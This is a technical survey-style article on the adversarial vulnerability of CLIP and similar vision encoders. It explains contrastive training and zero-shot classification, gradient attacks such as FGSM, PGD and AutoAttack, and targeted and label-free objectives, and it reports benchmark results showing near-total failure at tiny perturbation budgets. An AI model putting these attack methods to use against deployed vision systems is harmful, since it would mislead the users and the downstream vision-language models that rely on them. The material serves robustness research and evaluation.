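# Adversarial vulnerability of CLIP and other vision encoders pretrained on web-scale data

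## How CLIP classifies images and how attacks on it are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text. The image network is a vision encoder, which turns a picture's pixels into a vector of several hundred numbers called an embedding. Other programs work with the embedding instead of the pixels. The embeddings of two dog photographs point in more similar directions than those of a dog and a truck. The text network maps sentences into the same space, so a program can check whether a description fits a picture by comparing their embeddings. Engineers use the image encoder to sort and search pictures, and they build it into vision-language models, which respond in text to images.

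Developers train encoders like CLIP on hundreds of millions to billions of images from the web. These encoders handle sketches, odd camera angles and other natural changes that defeat older classifiers, but an attacker can make CLIP misclassify most pictures by changing every pixel by an amount too small to see. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026), a survey of defenses, reports that a change of 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is enough to make CLIP's predictions collapse.

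### Training on matched pairs

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) describe how they trained CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs by searching public web sources for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries, taking at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. Nobody labeled the images by class. They first trained a network to predict each image's caption, but it learned to recognize the classes of ImageNet (a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories) three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted only which words occurred. Training the model to match images with texts, instead of predicting words, was a further four times more efficient. CLIP therefore learns only which text, as a whole, belongs to which image.

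Training proceeds in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ pairs. The two encoders turn image $i$ into a vector $u_i$ and text $j$ into a vector $v_j$, both scaled to length one, so that the product $u_i \cdot v_j$ is the cosine of the angle between them. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_i\cdot v_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot v_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{u_j\cdot v_i/\tau}}\right].$$

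The left-hand logarithm treats each image as a multiple-choice question with 32,768 texts as the options, and the right-hand one does the same for each text over the images. The loss falls when matching pairs have a high cosine and the $N^2 - N$ false pairings have a low one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the softmax (the fraction inside each logarithm) reacts to differences between cosines. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and let training adjust it, but kept it from falling below 0.01 because training became unstable when the cosines were multiplied by more than 100.

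The only alteration to CLIP's training images was a random square crop. The loss does not penalize large changes in an embedding when the pixels change slightly.

### Zero-shot classification

A trained CLIP can sort images into classes for which it has had no task-specific training, and this is zero-shot classification. The user writes one description per class, usually "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns each description into a vector $v_k$. For an image with embedding $u$, the probability of class $k$ is

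$$p_k = \frac{e^{\cos(u,\,v_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(u,\,v_j)/\tau}},$$

and the class with the highest cosine wins. The wording matters somewhat, since a bare class name can be ambiguous: ImageNet contains both the crane that flies and the crane on a building site. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet from the "a photo of a" template and another 3.5 from averaging the embeddings of 80 templates. Their best model reached 76.2%, level with the original ResNet-50, a well-known image network that had learned from 1.28 million labeled ImageNet examples.

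Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a cat with two descriptions, "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the cosine similarities are 0.27 and 0.23. Dividing by a temperature of 0.01 gives 27 and 23. The softmax depends only on the difference, which is 4. Since $e^4$ is about 54.6, the cat gets 54.6/55.6, or about 98%, and the dog about 2%. That 98% comes from a cosine difference of only 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the cat's cosine drops to 0.25 and the dog's rises to 0.25, the two classes tie, and any further change in that direction makes CLIP label the photograph a dog. The attacker only has to move the image's embedding relative to the two text embeddings, which stay fixed.

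Some papers on attacks leave the temperature out of the formula, including *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025). Leaving it out doesn't change the winning class, but the probabilities in the example become 51% and 49%. The difference matters for attacks that follow the gradient of these probabilities.

### Encoders with other objectives

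Like CLIP, Google's SigLIP learns to match images with texts, but its loss classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch instead of ranking the pairs in a batch against each other. Meta's DINOv2 uses no text. It trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image and to predict the features of hidden parts. A masked autoencoder hides most of an image and learns to reconstruct the missing pixels from the rest.

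The last two have no text encoder, so they cannot do zero-shot classification, and a tester has to train a small classifier on their embeddings or attack the embeddings directly. In transformer encoders, which cut an image into patches, the embedding is often the final vector of an extra "class token" that gathers information from all the patches. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses this vector as the output of all its transformer models.

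### The budget and the attacker's access

An attack needs a limit on how far it may alter the picture, since otherwise the attacker could simply swap one picture for another. The usual limit is the ℓ∞ budget $\varepsilon$. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

An 8-bit image stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Testers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so budgets come in steps of 1/255. At 4/255, an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. The budget applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 values in a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations at 2/255 as completely imperceptible, and think a user paying close attention could notice them at 4/255.

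An attack's success depends on what the attacker can inspect as well as on the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target, so they compute the altered image on a substitute model and then use it on the target. Query attacks fall between these two, because the attacker sends many variants of an image to the target and estimates a gradient from the probabilities it returns.

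Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, ran all of these attacks on the same encoders, with 1,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 8/255. CLIP's ResNet-50 version, which classifies 59.85% of ImageNet correctly without an attack, fell to 0% under an iterative white-box attack. A query attack left it at 30.5%. Transferring images altered by the same iterative method on a substitute model left it at 54.3%. This is weak evidence that CLIP resists transfer attacks, because the substitute was an image network of a different kind. Schlarmann and colleagues found that altered images transferred far better between two vision-language models that share CLIP's encoder.

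### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The simplest gradient attack takes one step. It computes how the loss $L$ would change with each pixel value, then moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the true class and sgn for the sign. This is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. Some arithmetic shows why tiny steps add up. To a first approximation, such a step changes the margin between two classes by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values. With 150,528 values and a budget of 1/255, closing the 0.04 margin between cat and dog takes an average gradient of only about 0.00007 per value.

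Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step in smaller portions and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi$ clips any value outside the budget back to its edge. Taking several steps can make the attack much stronger than taking one. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the largest CLIP ResNet had 14.6% accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and 0% under an iterative version.

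PGD might still stop at a poor solution, since the loss has many local maxima as a function of the pixels. Mądry and colleagues tested this on small datasets of handwritten digits and thumbnails by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar loss values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

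The conjecture holds less well for PGD as people actually run it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness claims to two choices, a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss ($-\log p_y$, the usual training loss for classifiers). The gradient of that loss is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i,$$

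where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ before the softmax. When the model is nearly certain, $p_y$ is close to one and every other $p_i$ close to zero, so both terms vanish and the attack has nothing to follow. Multiplying all scores by a constant is enough to cause this, although it changes no decision. Croce and Hein showed as much on one published defense: PGD failed because almost every gradient entry was zero, and it began to work once they divided the scores by a constant.

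The gradient can vanish in CLIP because the model divides its cosines by a temperature as low as 0.01. When the cat and dog have probabilities of 98% and 2%, the gradient is still large enough to guide an attack. A cosine margin of 0.2 would give the runner-up a probability of about two in a billion, which half-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as robust only if all of them fail:

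- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it at set checkpoints when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes. In its basic form this loss is $-(z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i)/(z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3})$, with $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ the highest and third-highest scores, and any constant factor in the scores cancels.
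- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, again for nine target classes.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and gets 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein tested their AutoAttack ensemble on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defenses, uses AutoAttack for its reported scores. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defense.

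### What the attack optimizes

PGD increases whatever objective the attacker chooses, and work on CLIP uses three. The most common is the cross-entropy loss on the true label. The attacker knows that the image shows a cat, for example, and raises the loss for "cat" with no preference about which class replaces it.

A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on a label the attacker chooses, so that the model classifies the cat as a guillotine, for example. This is usually harder, because the chosen class must score higher than every other class, not only the true one. With a vision-language model, the target can be a whole sentence.

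The label-free attack uses no class at all. It maximizes the distance between the embedding of the altered image and that of the original:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\|_2^2,$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder and $\delta$ the perturbation. (The search has to start from a random point, since at $\delta = 0$ the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.) *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) lists it as one of two objectives open to someone attacking CLIP's image encoder. The attacker needs neither the class names nor the text encoder, so the attack works on DINOv2 as well as on CLIP and can harm any system that reads the embedding. Schlarmann and colleagues also use the same distance as a training signal, to make an encoder more robust.

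Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the cosine between an image embedding and a given text cannot change by more than twice the distance the embedding moves, divided by the length of the longer of the old and new embeddings. They proved this to compare an encoder before and after further training, but it holds for any two embeddings. The cat-and-dog margin depends on two cosines, so the embedding must move by at least 1% of its length to erase a margin of 0.04. An attack that ignores the classes can move the embedding that far and still leave the answer unchanged, because the movement may be in a direction that doesn't reduce the margin enough.

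### Accuracy, success rate and the smallest successful budget

Clean accuracy is the share of images a model classifies correctly without an attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attacker has altered each image within the budget. For an attack that only aims to make the model miss the true label, attack success rate (ASR) is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong. If an encoder classifies 80 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 20 after it, robust accuracy is 20% and ASR is 60/80, or 75%.

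For a targeted attack, ASR is the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's target class, which can be much lower than the share it misclassifies. Wang and colleagues wrote the name of a random wrong class onto each ImageNet validation image. CLIP's ResNet-50 predicted the written class for 40.42% of the images and the correct class for 22.61%. It assigned the remaining 37% or so to other wrong classes, and it had presumably misclassified many of these before the text was added.

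Any measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because the attack may have missed harmful perturbations. A stronger attack gives a tighter bound. *Robust CLIP* reports results from the two Auto-PGD attacks, with 100 iterations each, at 2/255 and 4/255. Fu and Zhang ran ten steps of PGD at 1/255, and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) uses ten steps at 4/255 alongside AutoAttack and one other method. Robust accuracies from such different set-ups should not be ranked together.

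Robustness is also harder to measure when a defense cleans or alters the image before the encoder receives it. An attack computed on the encoder alone may then fail even if the system is no safer. An adaptive attack takes the defense into account, for instance by computing gradients through the cleaning step too. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks have defeated earlier defenses that work at test time.

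Testing at a single large perturbation budget can hide differences in robustness, even with a strong attack. Each image has a smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and robust accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images whose smallest perturbation exceeds $\varepsilon$. If the budget is larger than nearly all of these perturbations, robust accuracy is close to zero, whether the typical image needed half the budget or a hundredth of it. Wang and colleagues measured both quantities on CLIP encoders and on ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same architecture, using DeepFool, a white-box attack that searches for a minimal change. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are vision transformers with patches of 32 and 16 pixels.

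| Architecture | Training | Accuracy at 8/255 | Median smallest perturbation | In steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.10% | 0.0020 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP | 0% | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.20% | 0.0022 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-101 | CLIP | 0% | 0.0003 | 0.08 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 9.30% | 0.0049 | 1.25 |
| ViT-B/32 | CLIP | 0% | 0.0008 | 0.20 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 3.70% | 0.0040 | 1.02 |
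| ViT-B/16 | CLIP | 0% | 0.0009 | 0.23 |

The two ResNet-50 models are equally vulnerable when measured by accuracy at 8/255, but the median smallest perturbation that fools the ImageNet model is ten times as large as the one that fools CLIP. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the order of the ResNet-50 models reversed: DeepFool needed a median of 0.0002 for CLIP's and 0.0001 for the ordinary one. The two ViT-B/32 models kept the same order as on ImageNet. All these medians are upper bounds, since a better search might find smaller perturbations.

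The median for every CLIP encoder in the table is less than a quarter of one pixel step (1/255). An ordinary 8-bit image file can't store a change smaller than one step, so a perturbation that small exists only in the decimal numbers inside the computer and disappears when the picture is saved.

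## CLIP under the smallest perturbations

A week after OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, Stanislav Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* tested whether small changes to an image could fool CLIP as they fool ordinary classifiers. Fort used CIFAR-10 and gave CLIP the ten bare class names, such as "airplane" and "frog", as the text descriptions. CLIP classified 87.37% of the test images correctly, slightly less than Fort could get from a small network trained for the task.

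Fort then ran a targeted attack. For a given image, he picked a wrong class and used the gradient of the cross-entropy loss toward that class to adjust the pixels a little at each step. CLIP usually gave the wrong class a probability above 90% in fewer than 100 steps. Fort picked the step size at random, and it worked well enough. He set no perturbation budget and reported no overall success rate. He wrote only that the altered images looked similar to the originals, so his result can't be compared directly with later tests that limited perturbations to 1/255.

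Fort also tested whether attacks on CLIP still work if the class names are reworded after the images have been altered. An ordinary classifier has a fixed output for each class, but CLIP's classes are pieces of text that a user can change. Fort computed altered images against one list of names ("cat", "dog", "automobile") and then classified them with a list of near-synonyms ("kitty", "hound", "car"). The attack often still worked. CLIP classified an image of an airplane that Fort had pushed toward "frog" as a "toad" when the second list included that word. The effect was much weaker with long descriptions, but some attacks succeeded even then. After Fort pushed another airplane toward "deer", CLIP matched it with "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers", though it matched the original photograph with "vehicle that flies in the air".

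### Where the perturbed embedding lands

CLIP compares an image with two class descriptions by taking the difference of two cosines. For frog against airplane this difference is $u \cdot d$, where $u$ is the image embedding and $d = v_{\text{frog}} - v_{\text{airplane}}$. An attack that moves the embedding by $\Delta$ changes the difference by $\Delta \cdot d$. If a user now swaps the words for "toad" and "plane", the text vectors give a new direction $d'$. When $d$ and $d'$ have the same length and the cosine between them is $c$, the same attack changes the new difference by

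$$\Delta\cdot d' = c\,(\Delta\cdot d) + r,$$

where $r$ comes from the part of $d'$ at right angles to $d$, and may help or hurt the attacker.

Suppose frog starts 0.04 behind airplane, and toad starts 0.04 behind plane. The attack raises frog by 0.08 relative to airplane, so frog finishes 0.04 ahead, which gives it a probability of 98% at a temperature of 0.01. If $c$ is 0.9 and $r$ is zero, toad gains 0.072 on plane and finishes 0.032 ahead, with a probability of 96%. If the new wording is so different that $c$ is only 0.4, it gains 0.032, stays 0.008 behind, and gets 31%, so the image is classified as a plane again. This would explain why Fort's images survived synonyms more easily than roundabout descriptions.

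Fort concluded that CLIP represents the altered image as the broad concept, and that the attack doesn't depend on a quirk of one label. His examples support the claim that the embedding has moved toward a region of meaning shared by "frog" and "toad". However, they are selected examples, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that adversarial images computed with the plain cosine score may fail to fool CLIP when the score uses richer descriptions of each class. A language-capable model wrote these descriptions, which were then refined to remove invented details. The paper's own attack lowers the image's average similarity to a set of such descriptions, so an attacker who expects the wording to change can prepare for it.

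The altered airplane may match the text for "frog" without its embedding lying among those of real frog photographs. Ten class names constrain at most ten directions in a space of several hundred, and the attack can change the embedding freely in the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, found indirect evidence that attacked images do end up somewhere unusual. They compared activations in an intermediate layer of CLIP for 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked photographs, and could mostly separate the two groups by amplifying directions that clean images barely use. Their attack had no target class, and an intermediate layer is not the final embedding, so the experiment doesn't settle where the embeddings of Fort's altered images lie.

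### From one dataset to sixteen

*Understanding Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao, Geng et al., 2023) was the first systematic study of how adversarial perturbations affect CLIP on new tasks. Using ImageNet and 15 other datasets, the researchers found that imperceptible perturbations significantly reduce CLIP's performance. They called the ability to withstand such perturbations on new tasks zero-shot adversarial robustness. Further training on a small set of adversarial images improved CLIP's robustness by an average of 31 points across the sixteen datasets.

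A network can become robust on the dataset used for its adversarial training and stay fragile on others. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tests for this by training on one dataset, attacking the model with full access to its weights, and measuring its accuracy on many datasets. OpenAI's original CLIP had no adversarial training, so the same test measures only how much zero-shot accuracy remains under attack.

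*Backdoor as Probe*, published in September 2026, tested undefended CLIP with a ViT-B/16 encoder and the single template "a photo of" plus the class name. Ten steps of PGD at 1/255 reduced average accuracy over 16 datasets from 63.6% to 1.0%.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 63.9% | 0.0% |
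| CIFAR-10 | very small photographs | 10 | 88.1% | 0.5% |
| Food-101 | dishes | 101 | 84.8% | 0.0% |
| EuroSAT | satellite views of land | 10 | 42.9% | 0.0% |
| STL-10 | photographs of animals and vehicles | 10 | 97.5% | 4.8% |
| PCAM | microscope images of lymph-node tissue | 2 | 48.4% | 7.4% |
| Average of all 16 | | | 63.6% | 1.0% |

Accuracy fell to 0.0% on eight of the sixteen datasets, including ImageNet. Random guessing would get a tenth of CIFAR-10 right, so the attacked model does far worse than chance. The ImageNet result fits the measurements by Wang, Jia and colleagues, who found a median smallest perturbation of 0.23 pixel steps for the same architecture, less than a quarter of the one-step budget.

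STL-10 and PCAM account for about three quarters of the accuracy that survived, and the other fourteen datasets average below 0.3%. The two seem to stand out for different reasons. Ten times as many images survive on STL-10 as on CIFAR-10, although both have ten classes and share nine of them. STL-10's photographs are larger and clearer, and CLIP classifies nearly all of them correctly. It probably places many of them so far from the nearest wrong class that a budget of 1/255 doesn't always move the embedding far enough. The attack might also have failed on some images because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks when the model is very confident.

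PCAM is a two-class dataset for detecting tumor in tissue samples. CLIP's clean accuracy on it is 48.4%, about chance, so the 7.4% accuracy that remains under attack can't reflect a robust understanding of tissue. With two classes, the attacker has only one wrong answer to target, whereas an ImageNet photograph usually has several plausible ones. One of the two class descriptions may happen to fit microscope images better in general, in which case CLIP would choose it for most samples, right or wrong, and some of the correct predictions would be hard to change. This is a guess, but such a bias could differ between encoders, and so does accuracy on PCAM under the same attack, which is 24.8% for CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder and only 0.2% for the larger ViT-L/14. On STL-10, the two encoders score 12.3% and 12.5%.

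EuroSAT shows that neither low clean accuracy nor having few classes is enough to protect a dataset. Its clean accuracy is also below 50%, and it has as few classes as STL-10, yet its accuracy under attack falls to zero.

### What a viewer sees at 1/255

At this budget the attacker can change each color value by at most 0.4% of the range from black to full brightness. Schlarmann and colleagues called perturbations twice as large completely imperceptible. Ordinary JPEG compression often changes pixel values by more than this budget allows.

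A change of one whole step in pixel value, 1/255, survives in an 8-bit file, unlike the median perturbations that Wang, Jia and colleagues measured. An attacker with that budget can therefore save the altered image and send it to someone, although rounding may weaken an attack that used fractions of a step.

Even this small budget leaves the attacker many options. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values, and even if only whole-number changes are allowed, each value can go down one, stay the same or go up one. (Values already at 0 or 255 have two options.) The number of different images within the budget therefore has about 71,800 digits, and all of these images look alike to a person. The attacker can use the gradient to find a harmful one in ten steps, without searching through them.

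Random noise of the same size usually has a much smaller effect. Each random change raises or lowers the margin between two classes by a tiny amount, and over 150,528 values most of these effects cancel. PGD picks the sign of every change so that their effects add up. If the gradient values are all about the same size, the total effect is larger than the typical effect of random signs by a factor of $\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 390. A photograph with camera noise of one or two steps can therefore keep its label while an attacked copy with smaller changes loses it.

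### Larger budgets and other attack objectives

At 4/255, *Backdoor as Probe* reports an average accuracy of 0.0% in each of its four dataset groups (general objects, fine-grained categories, scenes and specialized domains), under both PGD and what the paper calls AutoAttack. Allowing for rounding, STL-10, one of six datasets in the general group, kept at most 0.3% accuracy, and PCAM, one of four in its group, kept at most 0.2%. Vanishing gradients would probably have hindered PGD at 4/255 as well, so wide margins are the better explanation for most of the images that survived at 1/255.

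The paper's AutoAttack evaluation uses only one of the ensemble's four attacks, the targeted version of Auto-PGD, with 50 steps. For a defended model, this would leave the score in doubt, because one of the missing attacks might have succeeded. It matters much less here because plain PGD already brings accuracy to zero.

All these attacks used the true class label. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tried other objectives on ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps:

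- A cross-modal attack lowers the cosine between the image and the description of its true class, and ignores the other 999 classes. Accuracy fell from 63.9% to 0.0%.
- A targeted attack pushes the image toward a wrong class chosen in advance. They ran it with PGD on the cross-entropy loss, with the difference of logits ratio loss, and with Auto-PGD. Accuracy was 0.0% each time.
- A label-free attack lowers the cosine between the altered image's embedding and the original's, and uses no text at all. Accuracy was 0.1% with PGD and 0.0% with Auto-PGD.

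The zeros for targeted attacks are robust accuracies, not attack success rates, so they don't show how many images reached the chosen class. Fort's experiment is better evidence that an attacker can choose the outcome, though it used only ten classes and no fixed perturbation budget.

The label-free attack uses the least information. Its objective is equivalent to the squared distance from the previous section if both embeddings have length one, since then $\|a-b\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(a,b)$. Without labels, the attack risks pushing the embedding in a harmless direction, but at 4/255 it evidently moves the embedding so far that this hardly matters. The 0.1% of images that remained correct is what random guessing would score with 1,000 classes, as one would expect if the new embedding were unrelated to the original class. With only two classes, the same attack might leave a fair number of answers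 right by chance. The paper gives no label-free result at 1/255, where the embedding can move less and more images might still be classified correctly.

In their research poster *Trustworthy Foundation Models via Integrating Context*, Mao and Yang (2023) showed a photograph of a stupa, a domed Buddhist shrine, that CLIP mistook for a clock after an attack. They warned that CLIP would become "a single point of failure", because vision-language models such as LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP rely on its representation of the image, so an attack that breaks the encoder would fool them as well.

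## Natural image changes compared with adversarial ones

The encoders that fail under adversarial changes of 1/255 cope well with natural changes that anyone can see. In 2021 Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on natural distribution shifts, which are new kinds of images that were not computed to fool a model. The table compares their best CLIP model, a ViT-L/14 with 336 by 336 pixel input, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet labels, on five of their seven test sets. The ResNet-101 figures come from Wang, Jia and colleagues, whose benchmark includes the same test sets.

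| Test set | How it differs from ImageNet | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP adapted to ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | | 76.2% | 76.2% | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | a fresh collection made by the same recipe | 64.3% | 70.1% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, patterns and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% | 84.2% |
| ObjectNet | odd backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 32.6% | 72.3% | 66.2% |
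| ImageNet-Sketch | black and white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.2% | 75.3% |

ImageNet-A exaggerates the contrast. Its makers kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 got wrong, and a ResNet-101 probably makes many of the same mistakes.

For the last column, Radford and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to CLIP's embeddings of the labeled ImageNet training images. This raised accuracy by 9.2 points on ImageNet and also helped on ImageNet-V2, but accuracy fell on the other four sets. Part of the fall on ObjectNet is because the zero-shot model used ObjectNet's own class names, which raised its accuracy there by 2.3 points. When they fitted classifiers to a few labeled images per class, the advantage under shift faded as the number of images grew. They had no confident explanation for these results.

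### Effective robustness

A model that is better at ImageNet usually does better on sketches too, so accuracy on sketches alone is a poor measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separated the two effects. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models and found that accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on the shifted sets closely, along a straight line once they had transformed both accuracies $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$. If $\beta$ is the curve through the ordinary models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

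$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)).$$

An ordinary model has an effective robustness near zero, however accurate it is.

CLIP and the ResNet-101 can be compared directly because both have an ImageNet accuracy of 76.2%. On ImageNet-V2 the ordinary models lie almost exactly on the curve, so the ResNet-101's accuracy gives $\beta(76.2\%)$, about 64.3%. CLIP scores 70.1%, so its effective robustness is about 5.8 points. Moving from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 lowers accuracy by 11.9 points for the ResNet-101 and 6.1 for CLIP, so CLIP closes about half of the gap. Radford and colleagues report that CLIP closes up to 75% of the gap, but their figure averages all seven test sets and compares each with ImageNet accuracy on the same classes.

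Before CLIP, gains on ImageNet-V2 were much smaller. Among models trained on extra data and more accurate than a ResNet-50, Taori and colleagues list a maximum effective robustness of 2.1 points on that set. On ImageNet-R, extra data gave up to 29.1 points, though the effect varied from model to model. Most techniques meant to make classifiers robust gave no effective robustness on the natural shifts.

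### What made CLIP robust to natural shifts

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in several ways, so we can't tell from its scores alone which difference matters. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five differences: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the use of text in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

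They ruled out training set size based on earlier experiments by Taori and colleagues, who had trained models on fractions of ImageNet, from a half down to a thirty-second. Accuracy fell, but the models stayed on the same curve. However, Taori and colleagues warned that size might begin to matter only for sets larger than ImageNet.

To test the effect of training with text, Fang and colleagues needed images with both class labels and natural captions. Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, so they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 of its training images to make ImageNet-Captions. They trained a ResNet-50 on these images and captions with CLIP's contrastive loss, and trained the same network as an ordinary classifier on the images and labels. Both followed roughly the same curve, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the text encoder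 from OpenAI's weights, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

The models in this experiment were weak. The best one that learned from captions alone reached 31.5% on ImageNet, far below the accuracy of the CLIP models people use. A second experiment used data on which CLIP does become robust, YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr photographs with English text. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the photographs alone with SimCLR, a method that matches altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave labels for 1.7 million images, and fine-tuned the network on those as an ordinary classifier, without using a language model at any stage. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets, against 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images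 and captions.

Prompts made little difference either. In over a hundred experiments with different templates and class names, some prompts raised effective robustness, but only as much as mixing the model's answers with random guesses would, which lowers accuracy everywhere. Networks trained on ImageNet with image-only contrastive losses had little or no effective robustness.

Fang and colleagues concluded that the training images account for nearly all of CLIP's robustness, and that captions help indirectly by letting developers train on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes. They have strong evidence that the choice of images matters, but their view that diversity is the property responsible is an interpretation, since YFCC and ImageNet differ in other ways too. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found the same pattern with more datasets. CLIP models trained on any of six web datasets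 were robust to the ImageNet shifts, while those trained on ImageNet-Captions were not.

If CLIP is robust because its training set covers so much, it should fail on kinds of images that the set lacks. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified 88.4% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, compared with 92.5% for a linear classifier on the raw pixels. They found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. Photographs perturbed to fool a particular CLIP model are also missing from its training data, because nobody can compute them until the model exists.

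### Natural, synthetic and adversarial tests on the same encoders

The RoZ benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests CLIP on seven natural shifts, three synthetic ones and eleven adversarial attacks. The synthetic sets alter existing photographs without targeting any model. ImageNet-C, for instance, applies fifteen corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five strengths.

CLIP had positive effective robustness on the natural sets with every architecture tested, but its absolute accuracy was not always higher. The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP beat the ordinary ViT-B/32 by 25 points on ImageNet-R and by 10 on ImageNet-Sketch, but scored almost the same on ObjectNet (43.6% against 43.8%) and slightly lower on ImageNet-A.

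On the synthetic and adversarial sets, CLIP's accuracy was on average 11.8 points below that of ordinary models with the same architecture. This gap is weaker evidence of extra fragility than it seems, because these CLIP models are also 14 to 17 points behind on unaltered ImageNet. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness as comparable to that of the ordinary models. Better evidence of extra fragility is that the smallest successful perturbation on ImageNet was several times smaller for CLIP with all four architectures.

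Wang and colleagues also suspect that CLIP's natural robustness comes partly from training data that included the test images or close copies of them. They removed test images whose CLIP embeddings were very similar to those of images in YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data. CLIP's accuracy then fell on ImageNet-V2 but rose on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set.

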